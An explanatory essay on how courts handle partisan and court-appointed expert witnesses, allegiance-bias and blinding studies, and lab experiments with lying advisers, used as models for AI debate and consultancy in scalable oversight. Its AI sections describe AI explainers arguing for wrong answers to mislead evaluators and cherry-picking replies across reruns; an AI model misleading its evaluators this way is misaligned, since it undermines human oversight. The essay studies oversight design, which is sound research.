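# Partisan experts, neutral experts and gatekeeping in court as models for AI explainers

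## How courts use experts, and why AI researchers took an interest

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions as evidence because they know a field that the court does not. Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard, but an expert may tell the court what probably caused a tumour or why a bridge fell. The judge or jury deciding the case usually has no training in the field. Since 2018, some AI researchers have looked to this practice because they face a similar problem in working out how a person can decide whether to accept an answer from an AI system that knows more than the person does.

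In a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* essay, *Historical and practical considerations regarding expert testimony*, Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between rival expert opinions when both rested on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Courts call experts because jurors cannot judge the matter themselves, but when the experts disagree, the jurors have to judge it anyway. Hand, who later became one of the best-known American judges, was then a lawyer in private practice in Albany, New York. Scholars still quote the passage, including Hans and Saks (2018) in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*.

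Early courts put people who knew the trade on the jury, or asked skilled persons for an opinion that the court could adopt or reject. Calling experts as witnesses came later, and Hand thought it an anomaly. He proposed "a board of experts or a single expert, not called by either side", to advise the jury on the general propositions of their science that applied to the case (quoted in Dillon, 2018, *Expertise on Trial*). Ten years later Hand, by then a federal judge, was still complaining that courts "blunder along without the aid of unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance".

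Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and argues that the usual response, asking which expert seems more credible, is closer to an illusion than a solution. Juries still face the dilemma. Hans (2025) recounts in *Juries Judging Science* that opposing scientists have testified in the American lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup on whether the product caused the plaintiffs' lymphoma. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. After one trial that the manufacturer lost, the judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

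### Who does what in a trial

Dillon explains the division of labour with a slightly altered version of *General Electric v. Joiner*, a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1997. A 37-year-old electrician with lung cancer blames his 18 years of working around PCBs, industrial chemicals used in electrical transformers. He also smokes heavily and has a family history of the disease. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans, but he finds two professors of medicine who consider the claim plausible. They rely on mouse studies and on a new interpretation of human data that other researchers had collected.

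The electrician and the company he sues are the parties. Each side's lawyers gather and present its evidence, which makes the procedure adversarial. The judge runs the trial, rules on what the jury may hear and instructs the jurors on the law. The jury is the fact-finder, which means it decides what is true. If there is no jury, the judge is also the fact-finder, and in either case the experts make none of these decisions.

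A court evaluates the two professors in three steps. It first asks whether they are experts in the right field. American federal courts set this bar low, but a witness can still fail to meet it. Dillon mentions an appeals court that rejected a specialist in paved-road bicycle races who wanted to testify about the standard of care in mountain-bike races. The judge then asks whether the professors' method is reliable enough for the jury to hear. If it is, the jury must decide whether to believe them, very likely after hearing two equally qualified doctors who interpret the same studies the opposite way.

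The lawyer who called the expert goes first, using direct examination to bring out the expert's credentials, opinion and reasons. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 705, the expert may give the opinion without first stating the facts or data behind it. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the expert and can make the expert disclose those facts. Jurors usually learn during cross-examination about the expert's fee, past testimony for similar clients and any study that points the other way. When the other side calls its own expert, the lawyers swap roles. Experts testify under oath. Jurors mostly listen, although some courts, such as Arizona's, let them ask questions.

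*Expert Evidence* (Gross, 1991) examined reports of 529 civil trials that ended in jury verdicts in California in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, and half of those experts were medical doctors. In 57% of all the trials, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field, which is the problem Hand described.

### Party-retained experts, court-appointed experts and gatekeeping

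A party-retained expert is chosen, prepared and paid by one side of a case. Gross sees two separate dangers. The side picks its witness from everyone who might have testified, so the fact-finder hears a biased selection of the profession. Pay and preparation then push the chosen witness further toward that side. Complaints about such witnesses go back at least to an 1848 English treatise that Gross quotes. Its author, a judge, thought skilled witnesses perhaps deserved a jury's belief the least, because their views so easily came to match the wishes of whoever had called them. Experts who testify are often not well regarded by their own colleagues either. Gross replies to the lawyers who complain about these experts that lawyers themselves created the problem.

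The European Expertise and Expert Institute (EEEI), a think tank of judges, lawyers and experts, takes a more favourable view of expert witnesses in common-law countries (those whose law descends from England's). In its *Specific study of the CEPEJ on the Legal Professions* (2023), it argues that because of their oath these witnesses owe more to the court than to the side paying them, and that they risk criminal, civil and professional liability for breaking it. It concedes that the fee puts them at the least in a "conflict of loyalty". Whether the oath or the fee has more effect on experts' conclusions is an empirical question that the rules alone cannot settle.

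A court-appointed expert is chosen by the court and owes nothing to either side. Hand proposed something similar, but he wanted an adviser to the jury, while most modern rules provide for a witness. Under Rule 706 of the American federal rules, a judge may appoint an expert with or without a request from a party, and may ask the parties for names. The expert reports the findings to both sides, and either side may call and cross-examine the expert. In civil cases the parties pay as the judge directs. The judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, and the parties may still bring their own experts.

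American judges hardly ever use the power. Gross cites a survey of 417 active federal trial judges in which 81% had never appointed an expert under the rule and only 8% had done so more than once. The California trials contained 1,748 appearances by party-retained experts and no mention of a court-appointed one. Part of the reason is that appointing an expert can take a lot of work. In one federal case of the 1980s, the judge asked the parties to agree on five names. They could not, so the judge canvassed other judges and academics, checked the candidates for conflicts of interest and appointed an economist. But the work involved cannot be the whole explanation, because New York courts set up a ready-made panel of neutral doctors in the 1950s, with public money to pay them, and even in the first two years only 3% to 6% of personal-injury trials in the counties concerned used it.

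Trial lawyers also object on principle that jurors will treat the neutral expert's word as final, so whoever picks the expert picks the winner. The worry is greatest in disciplines that have split into camps. Gross counters this objection with 24 jury verdicts from a federal court in Pennsylvania, reached between 1958 and 1964 in trials where a doctor from a neutral panel had testified. Fifteen of the juries agreed with the neutral doctor and nine did not. The sample is too small to measure the doctors' influence, and a jury may agree with a neutral doctor because the doctor is right, but the nine contrary verdicts are hard to reconcile with the claim that such testimony decides every issue it addresses. Some American lawmakers have still sided with the trial lawyers. Tennessee's Rule 706 forbids judges to appoint experts of their own choosing on issues that a jury will try, unless another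 law allows it.

In continental Europe, the court normally appoints the expert. Procedure there is more inquisitorial, meaning that the judge or another neutral official gathers the evidence. Using 2020 data, the EEEI counted 30 European jurisdictions with both court-appointed and party-designated experts, 13 with only court-appointed experts, and two, Scotland and Northern Ireland, with only party-designated experts. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice states in its *Guidelines on the role of court-appointed experts in judicial proceedings* (2014) that the expert assists the judge but does not replace the judge. The judge may reject the expert's opinion but must give reasons. The commission shares the American lawyers' worry about divided disciplines and addresses it with rules for selecting experts. A court may appoint someone with a known scientific position,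 provided the opposite position can also come before the court, but it may not knowingly choose an expert for a certain view in order to steer the result.

The common-law and continental traditions are less distinct than they were. Italian courts appoint their own technical consultant, but the parties also have consultants, who send the court's consultant their observations and reservations. *Aspects of the Function of Technical Consultants in Civil and Criminal Proceedings* describes the parties' consultants as "technical defenders". According to *Comparative Aspects of Expert Evidence in Civil Litigation*, lawmakers in common-law countries have begun to encourage court-appointed experts, and those in continental countries are gradually coming to see some merit in hearing the parties' experts.

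In gatekeeping, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the fact-finder to hear. It concerns which experts are heard, not who hires them. American federal courts rely on it most, especially since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993. A continental court makes a comparable check earlier, when it examines an expert's competence before appointing them. Hans and Saks point out that gatekeeping moves Hand's paradox from the jury to the judge without resolving it. They quote a federal appeals judge who in 1995 described judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

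### The same problem with an AI system

Suppose that an AI system has produced a piece of research, and that a person who could not have done the work has to accept it or reject it. The system can explain what it found. The person can follow the explanation, up to a point, but cannot check it unaided. An AI system in this position is an AI explainer, and the person, or the weaker AI model, that decides after hearing it is the evaluator. (AI papers mostly write "judge" for the evaluator.)

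*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this gap. A person can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and can recognise when others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, are done well without being able to do them. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the person to spot. The paper gives the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the evaluator has never studied.

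They proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws. Both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them said the most useful true thing. That system wins and the other loses. Developers would train the systems by having a model play this game against itself, as other developers had done with Go and chess. In the case of the long proof, one debater names a particular lemma as the first mistake, and the other replies that it follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single step of logic, which the human can check without reading the rest of the proof. The scheme depends on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting.

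The comparison with courts dates from the original proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018). The post announcing it said that a human who understands less than the debaters may still be able to tell which has the better argument, much as a jury does with opposing expert witnesses. The paper adds that in legal argument, experts already explain details to judges and juries who have no knowledge of the field, and that a better understanding of when this reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

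Irving and colleagues also noted two ways their game differs from a trial. Debaters don't have to defend a given side and may even argue for the same answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, whereas a lawyer who refuted one argument out of five would not expect to win the case. They suspected that people would find this second rule unnatural and would need explicit instructions to follow it.

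Later experimenters dropped the free choice of sides, which brought their set-ups closer to a trial. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) defines debate as two AI explainers arguing for opposing answers before an evaluator, over a fixed number of rounds. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which that paper takes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single AI explainer argues for an answer that the experimenters assigned to it, often a wrong one, and the evaluator hears no opponent. In open consultancy, the AI explainer chooses its answer. In a recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human evaluators more accurate and consultancy did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that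 machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which several models discuss a question in turn and then vote, with no evaluator to decide.

### How an AI explainer differs from a human witness

Developers can copy an AI explainer, so they can have it debate itself, as in the 2018 design. The two debaters then have the same knowledge and training, which is never true of two opposing doctors in a courtroom.

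An experimenter can also rerun an AI explainer on the same question, with a different answer to defend and no memory of the first attempt. A human expert who testifies at a retrial remembers the first trial, as do the lawyers. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues had a program play the dishonest side once for each of the nine wrong digits, and repeated each game three times.

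For the same reason, a developer can test an AI explainer on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it, whereas a court usually knows an expert from a list of qualifications and some earlier cases.

A developer can use an evaluator's decisions to retrain an AI explainer. Training is the main use of those decisions in the 2018 proposal, and once it is over, the system may give its answer without holding a debate. A jury's verdict, by contrast, settles one case and does not retrain the expert.

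An AI explainer has no career, licence, fee or colleagues' respect to lose. The law's sanctions assume that the expert is a person. The Council of Europe's guidelines require a human being to take responsibility for an opinion even when the court has appointed an institution, and Slovenian courts cut an expert's pay by 1% for each day a report is late without good reason, up to 50%. Irving and colleagues also noted that people may have an inclination to tell the truth that a trained model would lack.

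## Forensic examiners who were told which side had hired them

Researchers can't easily tell from real trials whether a fee sways an expert, because each side chooses whom to pay. If the prosecution's psychologist rates a sex offender as more dangerous than the defence's does, the prosecution may have changed the psychologist's mind, or it may have hired someone who already thought that way. Daniel Murrie of the University of Virginia and Marcus Boccaccini of Sam Houston State University studied real trials of sex offenders and found that prosecution experts tended to give higher risk scores than defence experts gave the same offenders. In a report to the National Science Foundation, reproduced on the grants database Grantome, they write that these results "strongly suggested, but could not prove" that working for one side had biased the experts.

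In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested for allegiance bias, the tendency of an expert's opinion to shift towards the side that hired them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and randomly assigned them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

### The deception

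Murrie's institute emailed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists around the United States and offered them free training if they would return a few weeks later to score files for an out-of-state justice agency, at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the two-day training and all but ten returned.

Each examiner then spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group who were more likely to reoffend. In both roles, he hinted that there might be more paid work.

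The experts thought they were helping to decide whether the state should confine these men in a mental hospital after their prison sentences. Only four of the 108 guessed that the job was a ruse. The files came from real cases and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, included arrest documents, victims' statements, prison disciplinary records and earlier psychological evaluations. The researchers added an invented interview transcript based on each man's records. Everyone scored the same three main files, and some also scored a fourth, about a man with very few psychopathic traits.

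### The gap on each instrument

The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40, and the examiner has to decide such things as whether a person is "glib" or superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates how likely a man with a sexual offence on his record is to reoffend. It goes up to 12, and its scoring rules leave much less to the examiner's judgement.

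On all three main files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores averaging about three points higher than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest gap between the two groups on either instrument was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as a large effect. Three points can matter because examiners commonly treat a PCL-R score of 30 or more as a sign of danger.

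The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That comparison probably overstates the effect of hiring, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case the prosecution scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence scores from about 17 to 34, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post about the experiment. With that much scatter, some pairs would have been more than six points apart even without allegiance bias, so the three-point gap between the averages is the better measure of the effect.

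The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less. The prosecution expert's score was higher by more than twice the standard error (the typical size of a scoring error) in 18% to 20% of the pairs. RSOL Wisconsin reports that the difference between the groups was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

The difference between the instruments is consistent with bias growing as scoring relies more on the examiner's judgment. An examiner deciding whether a man is glib can favor either side without breaking a rule, and on a checklist with many such decisions, the bias can add up. Two instruments are too few to establish this, since they also differ in other ways. But if this explanation is right, a three-point gap on a structured checklist is a mild case. The researchers warned that allegiance bias may be stronger in diagnoses and assessments of emotional injury,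 which are less structured. The same concern may apply to experts who explain research findings to a court, since they usually have no scoring sheet.

Strict scoring rules also don't control what experts say about a score. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites research by Chevalier and colleagues in which experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them.

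The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that everybody thought allegiance was a problem "but almost nobody thought that it was their problem". Publicly employed experts suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones, but neither experience, specialty nor attitude towards sex offenders predicted who would show the bias. Murrie stresses that not every expert showed it, and thinks those who did were trying to be objective. If so, asking experts under oath whether the fee influenced their opinion will not reveal much.

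### Selection, drift and preparation

Besides the biased selection that Gross described, an expert may come to favour the client after being hired, or the lawyers may coach the expert towards a conclusion.

Lawyers can easily pick experts who favour their side because experts have track records. *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (Robertson, 2014) cites a study of doctors who often testified in lawsuits over brain injuries at birth. Only 21% of them split their cases almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Experts also choose sides themselves. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016), Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case, and for whom. Of these, 68% would work for either side or the court, 9% would refuse only the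 prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone.

There is less evidence on preparation. In a 1980 experiment by Sheppard and Vidmar, students watched a fight and then talked to a lawyer. Those who talked to a partisan defence lawyer later slanted their accounts in the defendant's favour. But they were eyewitnesses, and an expert giving an opinion may respond differently.

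Murrie's experiment isolates drift because it assigned experts to sides at random, which rules out selection. The experts spent only 15 minutes with a lawyer, compared with weeks or months of contact in a real case. Neal's conclusion that simply knowing who had sent the referral "corrupted" the experts goes a little too far, because the lawyer also made partisan remarks and hinted at future work. The experiment therefore cannot separate loyalty to a client from the lawyer's framing or the hope of another $400. It also had no group that believed it was working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both.

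In a real dispute, the three can add up. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, describe a comparison of X-ray readings from asbestos lawsuits. Radiologists working for the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, and a panel of "independent" radiologists found them 4.5% of the time. Defence lawyers had commissioned the panel, so the comparison shows how far apart the two sides' experts can be, but not who was right.

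Later experiments testing for allegiance bias have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert gave an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse to 159 people, over half of them students, who knew how psychologists assess a witness's credibility. Each participant learned from a letter and a phone summary that the client was the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegations, but they did differ in which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1, participants working for the defence averaged 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

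Half of the participants had listed the evidence and marked whether each item fitted each rival explanation, a method from intelligence analysis, but this made no significant difference. Two earlier teams had tried to induce the bias with the same set of letters, and only one succeeded. Otzipka and Volbert offered their participants a voucher for only €5 or €7, and the effect might have been larger with more at stake. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a careful procedure will protect an expert from bias if they know what the client wants.

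### Experts who do not know which side is asking

Blinding keeps experts from knowing which side hired them. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed that a side wanting an opinion could pay an intermediary to find an expert, perhaps by choosing at random from a list of people it had already screened for competence. The intermediary would pass the case to the expert, who would give an opinion without being told which side had asked for it.

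If the blinded opinion is unfavourable, the client may keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. A client that uses a blinded opinion at trial must disclose every other blinded opinion it has bought on the same question. Without that rule, a client could keep buying blinded opinions until one happened to be favourable.

Robertson's scheme lets clients withhold unfavourable opinions because he wanted lawyers to choose it without being forced. He argues that it can still lead to fewer errors than a single court-appointed expert. Suppose that a blinded expert is wrong 5% of the time and that each side consults one. The jury hears only a mistaken blinded expert if both experts wrongly favour the side that is in the wrong, since the other side will then withhold its expert's opinion. If the two errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The second opinion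 gives no protection if both experts are mistaken because their whole field is mistaken.

Some lawyers dislike the idea. The Schachtman Law blog post *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* objects that it takes control of a case away from the litigants, and that not every expert can read studies as critically as a lawsuit requires. The first objection is weak because the scheme is voluntary. The second is more serious because the scheme depends on how well the intermediary screens the experts on its list.

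Robertson and Yokum tested whether jurors would value a blinded expert, one who did not know which side had hired them. They showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. Neither expert was blinded in the control version, and in the other versions either the patient's expert or the doctor's was. The jurors found the blinded expert more credible. The odds of a verdict for the patient doubled when the patient's expert was blinded and halved when the doctor's was. In the control version 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent, so doubling or halving the odds would change that to about 63% or 30%. The simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000.

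This shows that jurors find blinded experts more persuasive, but not that blinding makes jurors more accurate. In the researchers' script the doctor's care was negligent, so a blinded expert testifying for the doctor drew jurors away from the correct answer. In real cases, blinded experts would deserve the extra trust only if they were right more often than ordinary experts, which a staged trial cannot establish.

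Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) looked directly at accuracy in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, a RAND Corporation report for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. They collected 580 usable responses from members of scientific societies. More than half of the respondents had served as expert witnesses. The researchers told some respondents that the prosecution had retained them and others that the defence had, and told the rest nothing about the client.

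The question was how likely it was that a defendant had used a stairwell, given that face-recognition software had identified them as having used it. About 10% of the people in the building had used the stairwell. The software correctly flagged 99% of those people and wrongly flagged 11% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 100 used the stairwell, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 900. Half of the people it flags therefore used the stairwell, so the only right answer is 50%.

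Among those who answered without help, 88% gave the wrong answer. Their answers were off by an average of 32.6 percentage points when they worked for the defence, 33.6 when they were blinded to which side had hired them and 34.8 when they worked for the prosecution. Overall, prosecution experts made somewhat larger errors than defence experts, but the difference was of borderline significance and disappeared when the researchers removed people who seemed to have misread the question. The researchers found no advantage from blinding.

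Wong and colleagues call the prosecution result modest evidence of allegiance bias, but their measure is poorly suited to detecting it. They recorded how far each answer was from 50%, without regard to direction. A prosecution expert who answered 10%, which would help the defence, was scored as making the same error as one who answered 90%. The manipulation was also weak, since the experts answered an online questionnaire and had no lawyer to please. The study is therefore better evidence that an expert can be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to the client than that blinding fails, for which it is poor evidence. People who had served as expert witnesses were less accurate than those who had not.

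Telling respondents that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously settled on 50%, the correct answer, helped a little. Those who answered first and then saw the panel's answer reduced their average error from 33.7 points to 27.7.

### Whether open partisanship is safer

A defender of party-retained experts can reply that jurors who know the defence is paying a psychologist also know which way the psychologist probably leans, and can allow for it. An expert who is blinded or selected by the court may lean just as far for some other reason, such as loyalty to a school of thought or a strong view of the death penalty, and jurors would have no warning. Robertson and Yokum's jurors found the blinded expert more credible, whichever side called the expert, so it is reasonable to worry that people will be less wary.

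It is a good argument for questioning blinded experts about their views and past work, but a weaker defence of the present system. Jurors who know who is paying an expert can infer the direction of the likely bias but not its size, and some experts in Murrie's experiment had none. A juror who took three points off every prosecution score would still have faced scores from about 9 to 32 in a single case. Robertson and Yokum point out that both sides have paid experts in most trials, so the lawyers' accusations of bias largely cancel out. Robertson adds that presenting one expert per side makes a minority view look as if half the profession holds it. Being suspicious of each witness does not correct that impression.

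### Blinding an AI explainer

It should be easier to blind an AI explainer than a psychologist, because a developer can give a fresh copy of the system the data and the question without saying who is asking or which answer they hope for. The developer can also test whether such hints change the answer by giving the same system the question with a hint in one direction, with the opposite hint, and with no hint. Murrie had to compare different people and had no neutral comparison, so he could not say which of them had been swayed.

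Removing the client's name may not be enough, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer someone wants. Human experts pick up such cues even when no client is involved. In a British study that Wong and colleagues describe, researchers showed fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners had previously judged to match, and suggested that the match was known to be false. Most of the examiners changed their minds. For an AI explainer, the intermediary's main job would therefore be to rewrite the question in neutral terms.

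An AI system explaining its own research already has a conclusion to defend. A developer could give a second copy the data and methods without the conclusion and ask it to reach its own. But two copies of one system are likely to share many mistakes, and Robertson's figure of one in 400 depends on independent errors. If both copies always make the same mistakes, the chance of being misled returns to 5%. This blinding is also impossible in consultancy and the usual form of debate, because the experimenters tell each AI explainer which answer to defend.

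Robertson's disclosure rule would matter more for AI explainers than it does for human experts. He argues that lawyers seldom consult one expert after another until one agrees with them, because each expert costs hundreds of dollars an hour, whereas repeating a soil test costs almost nothing. Asking an AI explainer again is more like repeating the soil test. Someone could ask a perfectly blinded system the same question fifty times and show the evaluator only the most convenient reply. The evaluator would need to see all fifty replies to guard against this.

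## Laboratory disputes with a known right answer

Murrie's experiment could not show which side's experts were nearer the truth, and researchers who study verdicts have the same trouble. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, quote the jury researcher Shari Seidman Diamond: "we cannot compare the jury's verdict with some gold standard of truth". They got round this by replacing the lawsuit with a maths problem, which has an answer key, and the opposing experts with two people who had seen the answer. They could then count how often the listeners were right. (Researchers who test debate between AI models use questions with known answers for the same reason.)

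### Two advisers who have seen the answer

The participants, 324 students at a large public university, answered two-option problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and had 60 seconds for each. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents and a blank cost nothing. One group worked alone. For the others, the experimenters picked two students before each problem, showed them the correct answer and let each recommend "a" or "b" to the rest.

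One of these advisers, the friendly one, earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The hostile adviser's payments were the reverse. The listeners knew that they had one adviser of each kind and that both were free to lie, but not which was which. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the experimenters passed on the recommendations so that nobody could judge an adviser by voice. They also changed the advisers often enough to keep any of them from building a reputation.

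Jurors know who called each expert, but they don't know which side is right, so they don't know which expert has a reason to mislead them.

Economists call statements "cheap talk" if speakers can make them freely and nobody can check them. In theory, the listeners should have ignored the advisers. If one says "a" and the other says "b", a listener who can't solve the problem learns nothing. Even matching recommendations should be worthless, because if listeners trusted them, the hostile adviser would lie to prevent a match.

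In some groups, the experimenters announced that any adviser who lied would pay a fine of $15, $5 or $1. The $15 fine makes honesty the best choice even for the hostile adviser, whatever the listeners do. With the usual 11 listeners, a hostile adviser who lies loses at least $9.50, because even if all 11 answer wrongly, the adviser earns only $5.50 before paying the fine. A hostile adviser who tells the truth loses at most $5.50, which happens if all 11 answer correctly. The listeners knew about the fine, so they could work out that both advisers deserved trust.

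The size of the fine hardly mattered. The chance that an adviser told the truth rose by 44 percentage points with the $15 fine, 45 with the $5 fine and 41 with the $1 fine. The smaller fines should have been much weaker. A hostile adviser gains 50 cents for each listener who answers wrongly and loses 50 cents for each who answers correctly, so a lie earns $1 for every listener it turns from a right answer to a wrong one. A $1 fine should therefore stop only lies that would mislead no more than one person, while a $15 fine should stop every lie, because a lie to 11 listeners can never earn more than $11. Perhaps the hostile advisers doubted that they could fool many people, or disliked paying fines.

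In some groups, the experimenters also checked the advisers' recommendations and replaced every false one with the correct answer before the listeners received it. In others, they did this only if a die landed on 1, 2 or 3. Some advisers could also argue. Each had three turns to give reasons and reply to the other, either choosing from a short menu of good and bad reasons or writing their own. The listeners read the transcript and then had their 60 seconds.

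### How much the advice was worth

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask who benefited, and on which problems. They called listeners unsophisticated if their SAT maths scores were below the group's median. These students were not weak at maths by national standards, since the best of them were at the 87th percentile. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents.

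| Arrangement | Less skilled listeners, all problems | All listeners, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 9 | 2 |
| Competing advisers | 7 | 13 |
| Competing advisers who exchange reasons | 27 | 12 |
| Competing advisers, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 36 |
| Competing advisers, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 40 |
| Competing advisers, checked half the time | 32 | −9 |
| Competing advisers, always checked | 26 | 38 |

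A listener who answered every problem would average 9 cents with 59% right and 35 cents with 85% right. Competing advisers alone did not help the less skilled listeners, who earned 7 cents. The more skilled listeners earned 19 cents with the same advisers, probably because they could often solve the problem and so see who was lying.

When the advisers could exchange reasons, the less skilled listeners earned 27 cents and the more skilled 34. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that the gap between them closed. That conclusion is a little strong because, although the seven-cent difference was not statistically significant, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 22 cents.

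The results on hard problems are more worrying. Listeners earned 12 cents when the advisers exchanged reasons, compared with 13 when they gave only recommendations. Nearly all the benefit of hearing reasons came from easy problems, on which earnings rose from 25 cents to 45. Yet in these groups the friendly adviser always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so listeners always heard a correct recommendation, with reasons, but on the hard problems they couldn't tell it was correct. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow, or that the advisers accused each other of lying.

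Oddly, when the experimenters checked half of the time, listeners lost an average of 9 cents on each hard problem, so they would have done better without any advisers. If the friendly adviser tells the truth and the hostile one lies, their recommendations match only when the experimenters have corrected the lie. A listener could simply accept matching recommendations, leave the other problems blank and earn 50 cents half of the time, or an average of 25 cents a problem.

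Without a fine, the half-time checks did not make the advisers noticeably more honest, but some listeners may have trusted the advisers too much because they knew about the checks. The figure may also be partly due to luck. When the experimenters added a $1 fine for advisers caught lying, earnings on hard problems rose to 43 cents, while a $2 fine raised them to only 14 cents. It is hard to see why doubling the fine would lower earnings so much. The groups did not all answer the same problems, and the 2009 analysis sorted problems only into easy and hard. Students working alone had solved some of the hard problems 46% of the time and others only 6%, so a group that happened to get the hardest ones would do badly under any arrangement.

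Listeners did not reach 50 cents even when the experimenters corrected every lie. Boudreau and McCubbins attribute this to boredom, mistakes and curiosity about what would happen. They mention an earlier experiment in which students could earn money just by predicting that an unseen coin had landed heads, whether or not it had, and only 86% did so. With the $15 fine, the less skilled listeners were right about 85% of the time, which is probably close to the best anyone could expect.

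The 2008 paper is more favourable to plain competition than the 2009 one. It reports that competing advisers improved listeners' decisions, but only because of the cases in which both advisers told the truth. Listeners who received two true recommendations were 37 percentage points more likely to be right. They seem to have assumed that advisers who agree must be honest, which was usually correct, because both advisers lied about the same problem only twice. This assumption helped only because some hostile advisers passed up the chance to disagree, and advisers with more practice in that role would do so less often.

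### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Boudreau and McCubbins are optimistic about trials because expert witnesses risk prosecution for perjury, which resembles the fine, and face cross-examination by lawyers, which resembles the checks. They conclude that reformers should strengthen these institutions instead of switching to inquisitorial procedure.

Both comparisons are doubtful. The experimenters could fine liars because they knew the right answers, whereas a prosecutor has to show that an expert did not believe the opinion they gave. If Murrie is right that his biased experts were trying to be objective, they would never have been fined for lying. Cross-examination is also a poor match for checking. The experimenters replaced a false statement with the truth, but a cross-examining lawyer only offers reasons to doubt a false statement, and the jurors must decide whether those reasons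 are good. This much more closely resembles the exchange of reasons, which failed on hard problems. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is closer to what the experimenters did, though most research can't take that form.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether courts should appoint neutral experts, because none of them compared a neutral adviser with the competing pair. And trials give jurors days rather than 60 seconds to understand an argument, which may help them with moderately difficult problems.

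### Hidden facts and who can ask about them

Some economists had expected competition alone to be enough. According to Boudreau and McCubbins's summary, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated decision-maker will reach a fully informed decision if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Their argument assumes that parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a court is about to award $40,000 when all the evidence supports $60,000. The plaintiff has a reason to produce the missing evidence. If the court is about to award $80,000, the defendant has a reason to do so. Whichever way the court is wrong, one party gains by correcting it, so the court doesn't need to consider what the parties have left out.

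This argument fails in the maths experiments because the advisers could fake their evidence by lying, and because the listeners could not recognise a correct recommendation on the hard problems. The argument also assumes that the party who would gain from a piece of evidence has it, or at least knows that it exists, but in many disputes only the other side does.

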